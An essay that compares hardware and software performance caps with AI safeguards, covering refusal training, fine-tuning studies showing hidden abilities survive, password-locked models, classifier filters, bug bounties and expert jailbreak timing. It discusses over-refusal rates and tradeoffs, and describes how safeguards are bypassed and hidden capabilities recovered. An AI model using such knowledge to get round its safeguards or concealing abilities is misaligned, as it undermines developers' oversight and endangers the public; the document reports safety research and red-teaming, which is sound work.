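The boom is evidence of supersonic flight but not of Mach 3, because an aircraft can produce one at any speed above Mach 1. Confirming Mach 3 would require radar data or readings from the aircraft's instruments. The story includes no engine damage, but India would have had little reason to publicise any after denying that the flight took place.

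Indian pilots have also reportedly said that they passed Mach 2.83 without an engine failing. These recollections circulate mainly among aviation enthusiasts online, and they are hard to assess without knowing the speed, duration and air temperature. They could still be true, because Belenko's higher figure of Mach 3.0 applied to aircraft without missiles, and the Indian aircraft were flying reconnaissance. A pilot who briefly reached Mach 2.9 might have stayed within that figure.

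An engine can also suffer damage without failing in flight. Hot turbine blades slowly stretch and crack, and mechanics may find the damage only at the next inspection. The pilot could then truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong, even though the engine needed an early overhaul. Maintenance records would be better evidence than pilots' memories, and they might show that Mach 2.83 was a sensible limit even if every aircraft that exceeded it landed safely.

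### Who paid for the engines

The Soviet military obeyed the limit largely because it owned the engines and would have had to pay for the damage from exceeding it. It also gave the pilots their orders and decided which missions were worth the wear. A pilot who exceeded the limit risked punishment and, if both engines failed, his life.

A pilot who exceeded the limit would also have struggled to hide it, because mechanics would almost certainly have noticed a ruined engine. The report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists a flight recorder among the equipment the American team at Hakodate was to examine, so commanders may also have been able to check a pilot's speed after he landed. It isn't known whether they did so routinely.

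This kind of enforcement can work when the operator pays for the damage. Suppose that exceeding the limit has a probability *p* of ruining engines that cost *C*, and that the extra speed is worth *V* to the operator. Exceeding the limit is then worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *p* × *C*. On a training flight *V* is close to zero, so even a small risk to the engines is a good reason to slow down.

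The restraint weakens when someone other than the operator suffers the loss. An operator who bears only a tenth of the loss will break the limit for a tenth of the benefit that would otherwise be needed. This is a serious problem for any comparison with AI. Someone who gets round a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon does not damage the model, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Punishment could make that person bear some of the consequences, but only if somebody can identify them.

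The case for a limit also depends on the mission. In Egypt, extra performance was more valuable because the Soviet Union wanted to photograph Israeli defences and show that its new aircraft worked. Test flights had also helped its engineers judge the risk, and their estimate of the chance of damage had fallen. Both changes favoured a looser limit. The choice was simpler still for a pilot with Israeli missiles behind him, because losing the aircraft would be far worse than ruining both engines.

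In a nuclear war, pilots might have ignored the limit. A pilot who could catch an American bomber only by flying at Mach 3.2 would have had a strong reason to do it. His commanders would probably have approved, since the bomber could destroy a city and the engines were replaceable.

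## Software limits on graphics cards, car batteries, satellite receivers and jet engines

Unlike the MiG-25's pilots, owners of products with software caps can often exceed the limit without damaging anything. Nvidia's limit on a graphics card failed about three weeks after the card went on sale. The thrust ratings of a common airliner engine have lasted for decades, although much simpler hardware sets them.

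### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A graphics card does many simple calculations at once, which suits video games and also suited Ethereum mining, in which people earned cryptocurrency by running calculations that helped to confirm transactions. In early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find them. On 18 February Nvidia announced that its GeForce RTX 3060, due out a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half its full rate. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would look for signs of the Ethereum algorithm and slow the card down when it found them (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Games would still run at full speed. Nvidia did not limit older cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

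Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards with no display outputs. Wuebbling presented these as more efficient for mining, but the figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* suggest otherwise. The RTX 3060 Ti, a slightly more powerful gaming card without the cap, made 60 million mining calculations a second on 120 watts, while the smallest mining card made 26 million on 125 watts. The gap is large, though the comparison may favor the gaming card because its figures came from a mining website whose users probably tune their cards.

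Miners therefore had a strong reason to want the cap gone. Lifting it would double a card's output without damaging the card. Because cards were scarce, that was worth about as much as a second card.

Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software prevented anyone from removing the RTX 3060's mining limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. In mid-March, Nvidia released a test driver for software developers that lacked the complete limiting code. Two German technology sites confirmed that the card mined at its full rate with it, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The handshake presumably did not block this driver because it was genuine Nvidia software.

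Nvidia said it had mistakenly included code meant for internal development, and it withdrew the driver. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* noted that many other websites had copies by then. A later driver brought the limiter back, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but miners who had the withdrawn driver had no reason to install it. Nvidia went on to cap other gaming cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored the full mining rate on most of them. The cap lost its purpose four months later, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

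### Tesla's locked battery capacity

Tesla once sold Model S and Model X cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries that software limited to 60 or 70. This let it offer a cheaper car without making a smaller battery. Owners could unlock the remaining capacity at any time by paying through their online accounts (Korosec, 2017, *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars' Battery Life During Irma*). The price was $6,500, according to Business Insider's *This is how Tesla was able to increase range*, though other reports give different figures. So many owners paid that Tesla eventually stopped selling the cheaper version.

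In September 2017, a Tesla owner preparing to flee Hurricane Irma in Florida asked the company to unlock the car's full battery. Tesla agreed, and remotely did the same for other cars in the state. Most owners found out when they started their cars. The range of a Model S 60 rose from 210 to 249 miles (338 to 401 km), according to GBH's *Tesla Remotely Expanded Car Batteries Near Irma's Path, and Questions Linger* (2017). The storm reached Florida on 10 September, and Tesla said the extra capacity would last through 16 September (Morris, *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma*, 2017).

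Tesla could do this because its cars stay connected to its network after the sale, which also lets the company remove features. David Friedman of Consumers Union, an American consumer group, told the reporters that Tesla had also temporarily removed automatic emergency braking from some cars. He argued that governments should not let carmakers change a vehicle's functions "at a whim", especially where safety is involved.

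A car owner had less to gain from breaking the lock than a miner did, because it could save no more than the price of the upgrade, and only once per car. The owner would also risk a dispute with the company that supplied the car's warranty, updates and fast chargers. The reports on Irma don't mention any owners unlocking their own batteries, but this is weak evidence, because the reporters were covering Tesla's decision and had no particular reason to look for such owners.

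### Speed limits in satellite navigation receivers

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, and it can guide either a hiker or a missile. The United States long treated a GPS receiver as a military item if it was designed to work "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater" (18.3 km and 1,852 km/h). Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV* reproduces this wording. Manufacturers still call these figures the CoCom limits, after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

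New American export rules for satellite receivers took effect on 31 December 2016 (Office of Space Commerce, *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated*, 2016). The main threshold is now 600 metres per second (2,160 km/h) at any altitude. It comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement among 35 governments to restrict exports of missile technology, and applies to receivers designed or modified for use in the air (MTCR, *Technical Annex*, 2024). The United States has put military receivers of this kind on its arms list and civil ones on a separate list of commercial goods (Kim, *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, 2022). Typical commercial receivers fall into a less restricted category.

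A MiG-25 flying at its usual height and at its service limit of about 835 metres per second would exceed both the old and the new thresholds, so an ordinary modern receiver on board would probably stop giving the aircraft's position.

The rules make it harder to export receivers that work at higher speeds. They don't require a receiver to switch itself off, but manufacturers add the software limit to keep their products out of the controlled category. Nvidia has reduced the capabilities of some of its AI chips for a similar reason. A manufacturer can lawfully remove the limit, though the *RIDGE Generic Datasheet* (2022), for a commercial receiver, warns that export licensing restrictions apply to removing that receiver's velocity limit. Satellites need receivers that work at several kilometres per second, and Kim notes that American companies can export these to 37 allied countries without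 a licence.

Manufacturers have interpreted the thresholds differently. Make:'s *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH* (2011) pointed out that some receivers stop only when they pass both of the old limits, while others stop at either one. Inventek Systems' *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed* describes a receiver that stops when it passes both limits, or when it exceeds 600 metres per second at any height. According to Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a Trimble receiver stops above either 1,000 knots or 18,000 metres. The difference matters to people who fly weather balloons, which drift slowly but can climb well above 18,000 metres.

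Some receivers have limits far stricter than the export rules require. In *LG290P altitude limit*, a thread on the manufacturer Quectel's forum, Mag complained that a receiver used to track holiday flights lost its position at 10 to 12 km, where airliners cruise. The reply cited the CoCom limits on altitude and speed, although airliners fly well below both. A manufacturer has little reason to set the limit precisely, because few customers go near it and breaking export law can be very costly.

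These limits have lasted for decades, largely because most owners never notice them. A phone or a car will never reach 1,000 knots. People who need a faster receiver can often buy one or apply for a licence, and few people seem to need one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rules for several kinds of controlled receiver in *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018), it expected the change to produce 12 licence applications a year.

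A government building missiles is more determined to get around the cap. The satellites broadcast their civil signals to everyone, and the cap exists only in the receiver, so a country with capable engineers can build a receiver without one. The cap probably does more to stop people from using cheap commercial receivers in improvised weapons than to hold back a national missile programme. There is little public evidence on how well it does either.

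### Airliner engines with several thrust ratings

The CFM56-7B powers the Boeing 737-600, -700, -800 and -900. Its manufacturer, CFM International, rates it at 18,500 to 27,300 pounds of thrust (82 to 121 kilonewtons), so the most powerful version has 48 percent more thrust than the least powerful. The versions share largely the same hardware. They fall into two main groups, and within each group a data plug on the engine's control computer sets the rating, according to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce. The maintenance blog article *CFM56-7B Identification Plug* explains that the computer holds the settings for every version and that the plug stays with the engine when mechanics replace the computer. A replacement computer therefore can't accidentally change the rating.

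Some airlines want more thrust. FlightGlobal's *CFM56 rating* reported that a 27,300-pound version, 1,000 pounds above the previous maximum, was entering service on heavier 737-800s. But airlines also have a reason to choose less. As an engine wears, its exhaust gets hotter at a given thrust and approaches the maximum permitted temperature. Aircraft Commerce describes how an airline can start an engine on the 737-900 at one of the highest ratings, then move it to a smaller 737 at a lower rating once that temperature margin has run out. This move, which is derating in the strict sense, restores some margin and lets the engine fly longer before its next overhaul.

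A lower thrust rating can also protect the aircraft. If one engine fails, the pilot must use the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. Koyovis, a contributor to an aviation question-and-answer site, points out that the rudder on a shorter 737 is closer to the engines and has less leverage, so it cannot offset as much thrust from the remaining engine. A setting that is safe for the engine might therefore be dangerous on the shorter aircraft.

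Regulators treat the rating as part of the approved design. *E37NE Rev 13* (2016), an American certification document for the closely related CFM56-5B, lists the identification plug alongside the fuel pump and the control computer. EASA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet No. E.115 for Engine LEAP-1B series engines* (2022) lists each version of the successor engine as a separate certified model.

An airline that secretly raised an engine's rating would be flying an engine that no longer matched its certificate. Mechanics would have to falsify the maintenance records, and the flight recorder might still show the extra thrust. After an accident, the airline could lose its insurance and face claims from the victims' families. It would be taking these risks for a higher rating it could buy lawfully. Airlines don't appear to do this, although a successful case would leave little public evidence.

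### Who holds the device and what they gain

| Product | Typical holder | Gain from lifting the cap | Likely cost of doing so without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | Miner | Double the mining output | Very little |
| Tesla with a locked battery | Driver | About 39 miles of range, or the price of the upgrade | Loss of warranty or support |
| Satellite receiver | Hiker, driver or phone owner | Usually nothing | Prosecution for an illegal export |
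| CFM56-7B | Airline | More thrust, with faster wear | Grounded aircraft, lost insurance, legal claims |

Users' incentives and outside oversight, rather than technical strength, explain which locks held. Nvidia's card had checks linking three separate components, but thousands of owners stood to profit from defeating them. Mechanics can quickly change the plug that limits the engine, but airlines would mostly lose by misusing it, and inspectors check their work.

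Nvidia released the driver itself by mistake, so miners did not, strictly, break the cap. They could install the driver at home without asking anyone. The same mistake would have mattered much less in aviation. If CFM had accidentally sent an airline plugs for a higher rating, the airline would still have needed approval to fit them, and its mechanics would have had to record the change.

A cap is also harder to maintain when many people own the product. Once one person finds a way to remove it in software, everyone else can copy the method with almost no effort, so the cap has to withstand the most skilled owner. By contrast, an airline that altered one engine would not make it easier for other airlines to deceive their own inspectors.

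Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributes, but together they suggest that the strength of a software cap depends on how strong the holder's reasons are for leaving it alone. Those reasons vary between people with the same device. Nearly everyone who owns a satellite receiver stays within its speed limit without knowing that it exists, so their compliance is almost no evidence about whether the limit would stop a missile builder.

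Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model is in much the same position as the miner, because they have the whole system at home and need nobody's approval to change it. A customer who uses a model on its provider's servers lacks that freedom, and none of the four products has an equivalent arrangement.

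## Training a model to refuse

Nvidia's engineers wrote the code that slowed the RTX 3060, so they knew which lines enforced the cap. When a developer trains an AI model to refuse, the cap is a pattern of behaviour in the same weights that hold the model's abilities, and the developer writes no code to enforce it. Experiments on small models, and tests of a leading model in late 2026, suggest that the abilities usually remain after this training.

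### From predicting text to declining requests

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, predicts what comes next in a piece of text. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. It has no particular tendency to refuse a dangerous request.

Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples that pair a request with a good response, usually a helpful answer but sometimes a polite refusal. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make each example response more probable. With enough varied examples, the model also declines similar requests that were not in the training set.

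Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own responses, a grader (often another model) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a reward that penalises breaches of its safety policy, more heavily when they are clear or severe. Responses within the policy earn a reward for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by explaining the refusal and offering an alternative. The model is meant to answer harmless requests fully, give only the safe part of an answer when the information has both good and bad uses, and refuse outright only when it cannot fulfil the request safely.

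The sizes of these rewards affect how cautious the model becomes. Suppose a full answer earns *h* if it stays within the policy and loses *s* if it doesn't, while a refusal always earns *r*. If *q* is the probability that a full answer breaks the policy, answering has the higher expected reward when

(1 − *q*)*h* − *qs* > *r*, or *q* < (*h* − *r*)/(*h* + *s*)

With *h* = 1, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 1, the model does best by refusing once *q* passes 35 percent. If the developer raises the penalty *s* to 4, the threshold falls to 14 percent. Real training is messier, and a model can also give a partial answer. But a heavier penalty for harmful answers tends to make the model refuse more requests that are probably harmless.

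### An answer and a refusal in the same weights

Suppose a newspaper wants a crossword assistant that gives hints but never solutions. The newspaper takes a model that can already solve the clue "Capital of Australia (8)" and fine-tunes it on a few thousand conversations in which the assistant declines to give the solution and offers a hint. When a reader asks for the answer, the fine-tuned model declines and says that the city lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne. It can give that hint only because its weights still hold the information about Canberra.

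Nothing in the training rewarded the model for losing the answers. The algorithm scores only responses, so a model that withholds the solution scores at least as high as one that has lost it. In this case losing the answers would lower the score, because the hints would get worse. Withholding also probably takes a smaller change to the weights, because one general tendency covers every clue, while deleting the answers would mean changing what the model has stored about thousands of separate words.

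Dangerous subjects are similar, up to a point. A model that gives doctors good advice on treating poisoning has to contain a lot of information about poisons.

### The wrapper experiments

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, investigated whether fine-tuning removes a model's earlier abilities or only changes how the model uses them. They chose models simple enough to examine internally. They built abilities directly into some, which had just three layers, and trained others on artificial strings of letters.

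In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions, every training string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one. If counting b had been rare in the original training, the model relied on this shortcut and did well on new strings only when they also had one more b than a.

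Jain and colleagues then removed just 5 to 15 of the network's units after gentle fine-tuning, and the model got better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. They concluded that fine-tuning had added a small "wrapper" that changed the output of the old ability but left the ability in place.

They also retrained models on the original task to see how quickly the ability returned. Models whose original training had included plenty of b-counting recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Those with very little needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a comparison model that had started out counting b's. This difference is fairly modest, so it is weaker evidence than the quick recoveries.

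Another experiment, on models that write simple English stories, was closer to refusal training. The models first learned to include features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned them in three ways to leave twists out and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the faster of two fine-tuning rates.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
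|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Randomisation allows the fairest comparison, because it cut twists to 12 percent, the same share as in the model that had never trained on them. The twists then came back faster than that model learned them. However, nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so 56 percent against 31 percent would be nine stories against five. The models' prediction errors are stronger evidence. In the models that had once written twists, they fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

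Fine-tuning sometimes changed more than a wrapper. When the researchers made larger adjustments to the weights and offered no shortcut, one of the three-layer models changed which letters it used in its calculation. The result therefore depends on how strongly developers train the model. The models in the study were also far simpler than a commercial chatbot. Jain and colleagues warned that later training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

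### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden abilities in larger models, with about 7 billion weights each. The researchers trained each model to perform well when a request contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, which in most of the tests had 1 billion weights. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password.

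The main tasks were writing short programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

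One example cannot teach a model to program, so the locked model must still have had the ability. With an ordinary refusal-trained model, it is harder to tell whether further training recovers an old ability or teaches it again. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability they already knew the model had.

Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. But training on examples from a subject that wasn't locked restored much less performance.

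Recovery was less reliable when the researchers supplied no correct answers and only marked the models' own attempts right or wrong. The models regained most of their ability to write programs and explain faulty code. They did worse at mathematics, because the weak model they imitated solved so few problems that there were few correct attempts to reward.

The password lock is only a rough stand-in for refusal training, since a locked model answers poorly where a refusing model declines to answer. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that abilities hidden for other reasons might be harder to recover, and they made no special effort to strengthen their locks.

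A lock seems somewhat harder to remove if the model learns it from the start. In another experiment, small models with 18 million weights learned to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Some learned the lock together with the task, while others learned the task first and the lock afterward. Unlocking the models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples as unlocking the others, although the total was still small.

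### Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion with tests of a commercial model. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, several variants of its flagship model. They came from the same saved version but had different safeguards, and one had no biological safeguards.

Four variants scored between about 59 and 62 percent on a test of virology knowledge, far above the expert baseline of 21.6 percent. If the safeguards had removed much of the knowledge, the scores should have differed more. Some variants differed only in the filters around the model, so part of the agreement is unsurprising. The scores also leave out any questions the model refused, which could distort them if those questions were unusually hard or easy.

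With the filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help with one high-risk biology task, although OpenAI's previous pre-release models had refused all of them. The variant sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This reduced the direct risk, but the help might still have applied to the dangerous version. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI took no more than two weeks to supply an updated variant that refused every request.

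The cause of the early variant's low refusal rate is unclear. It could have been a side effect of other training or a decision to rely more on filters. The low rate showed up only in a test with the filters off. Ordinary users would probably never have noticed it, because the filters blocked the task in every variant with full production safeguards.

Anthropic also sells the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it.

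### Context, cost and sturdier refusals

The red line on a MiG-25's Mach meter stayed in the same place whether the pilot was training or being chased by a missile. A model trained to refuse can take the situation into account. For example, a request for a list of a school's entrances and closing times is ordinary from a parent, but worrying from someone who has spent the conversation describing a grudge against the staff.

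Newer models seem to be getting better at this. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before making it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, responded more safely in serious cases where the danger came from the wider context and no single request was openly harmful. The model also applied its limits for users under 18 more consistently.

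Dishonest users can also exploit a model's reliance on context. Anyone can claim to be a nurse or a security researcher, and the model usually has no way to check the claim.

Refusal training adds almost no computation to running a model. It needs no second program to check each request, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. Its effects are also stored in the weights, so when a developer publishes a model, a copy run elsewhere still refuses until somebody alters it, even though the filters on the developer's own servers no longer apply.

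New training methods have also made refusals harder to get round. OpenAI tested its models with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 59 percent. At the older model's rate, it would be over 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that fails once will often fail again. The provider may also close the account before the tenth attempt.

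The higher refusal rate doesn't show whether the new training changed the underlying ability, because it could come from a wrapper that covers more kinds of request. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with small models locked from the start suggest that training can embed a cap more deeply without making it permanent. A sturdier wrapper may still be enough to stop somebody who can only send messages to the model.

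### Wrongful refusals and missed requests

A wrongful refusal affects somebody who has done nothing wrong, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer testing her own company's network. Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, even a low error rate produces many wrongful refusals. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 9,999.

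Developers report both kinds of error in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. But some responses to people discussing suicide or self-harm had become worse. The company largely dealt with this by changing the model's standing instructions on Anthropic's own website, and planned to improve the training later. People using the same model through another company's app might not get the new instructions.

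A model can make two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and reducing one can increase the other. In cyber-related tests of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. A heavier penalty for harmful answers during training would produce this pattern, although other training changes could too.

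A model can reduce both errors by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The probability *q* then moves closer to 0 or 1, and fewer requests fall near the threshold for refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The tests used difficult requests, some from real use and some from people deliberately trying to make the model fail, so they don't measure error rates in everyday conversations.

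Filters also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. For Fable 5.1, which was better at cyber tasks, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses while it worked to make them more accurate.

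## Filters that check requests and answers

Unlike refusal training, filters don't change a model's weights. Most are classifiers that check messages on their way to and from the model, so a provider can replace one without retraining the model. Filters can also make up for missing refusals, as OpenAI's did for the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. They have become much cheaper and harder to defeat since early 2025, though expert testers still find ways past them.

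### One request through a guarded system

A user who asks a chatbot which common pesticides are most poisonous to people might be a farmer, a worried parent or a poisoner. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, so it can judge the user's words and usually the earlier conversation, but not the answer. It may block the farmer because the question mentions poison, or pass a harmful request worded innocently.

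The model then receives the request and may refuse it because of its training. If it answers, an output classifier checks the text as the model produces it and can stop the answer partway through. This classifier can judge the answer itself, but if it doesn't also receive the question, it can miss an answer that is harmful only in context.

Account monitoring compares many conversations. Several questions about pesticides may each be harmless but worrying together, especially if the same person also asks how doctors detect poisoning. OpenAI expanded the context it monitors for high-risk users of GPT-6 Astra and trained the model to refuse more cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A person can still avoid some of these measures by spreading questions over several accounts.

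Human reviewers can weigh circumstances better than a classifier can, but they are slow and can read only a tiny share of the traffic, so they mostly depend on earlier stages to pick out the right cases.

| Stage | Information available | When it acts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Request and earlier messages | Before the answer | Misjudging what the user wants |
| Model | Request and earlier messages | When it starts to answer | Believing a false explanation |
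| Output classifier | Answer, sometimes with the request | During the answer | Missing the context |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations | Usually afterwards | Missing links between accounts |
| Human review | Selected conversations | Hours or days later | Never receiving the case |

When the filters on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the system tells the user and passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The user may still get an answer, but from a model that can do less harm.

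Several imperfect filters can work well together if they make different mistakes. If an input classifier and an output classifier each missed 10 percent of harmful exchanges, and their errors were independent, only 1 percent would get past both. In practice, the same disguise may work against both, so the figure would probably be between 1 and 10 percent.

Errors can also come from the software that connects the stages. In one of Anthropic's tests, the output classifier flagged harmful answers, but a programming mistake let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after each flag. As a result, the tester seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely.

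### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

That test was part of the work Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in January 2025 as *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted content. The chemistry rules, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with purifying certain dangerous chemicals.

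The researchers used AI to turn these rules into training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests in each category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers translated and reworded the examples to make them more varied, and added simulated attacks. They also included many harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them.

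This method lets a developer cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect them from real criminals. But the classifiers can inherit mistakes from the rules or from the model that wrote the examples.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers at about full detail.

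The prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions, which made it harder to defeat but less useful. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic reported that the filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

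The two sets of results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. The practical version had the low refusal rate but was tested only against automated attacks. A company deciding whether to use the filters would have wanted both results for a single version.

### A cheaper and stronger successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later human testing of a system of the first design found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries. Each was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions, and testers said these took an average of 27 hours each.

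The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate. Only one worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

Two vulnerabilities is a small number to base a comparison on. At the earlier rate, testers would have found about four in that many queries, and they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The exchange classifier was probably better, but this test doesn't establish by how much.

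It also took about 50 percent more computation to run than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a lightweight classifier to screen every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent, to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier could raise many false alarms because an alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal. With other improvements, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4, and testers found vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as before.

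The final version reduced computation further by using a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers for each token. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. It screens all the traffic, and a second stage checks the exchanges it flags, using a probe combined with a separate classifier.

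This version needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing. If the original 23.7 percent is a fair starting point, the extra computing needed for filtering has fallen to roughly 1 percent. When Anthropic ran the filter silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

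Bug bounties can miss attacks that better-equipped testers would find. No bounty tester fully defeated the intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and much effort. The final version's clean record may be partly due to who tested it.

Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on difficult science questions, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. A novice who cannot check the answers would have trouble using such an unreliable model to make a weapon. The difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks might reduce the score less. The model's performance recovers once the attack ends, whereas engine damage from flying a MiG-25 too fast remains after the plane slows down.

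### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long an expert takes to defeat it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. For the later one, they needed a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

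Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found that protection was often much weaker outside biology. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public attack competition, the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them.

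Progress has been uneven. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 test of GPT-5.5, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The biology test took slightly longer, but the two subjects had different defences, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have done better. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers including the UK institute had spent thousands of hours attacking it by 12 June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of the company's five levels, but this does not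 rule out less severe ones.

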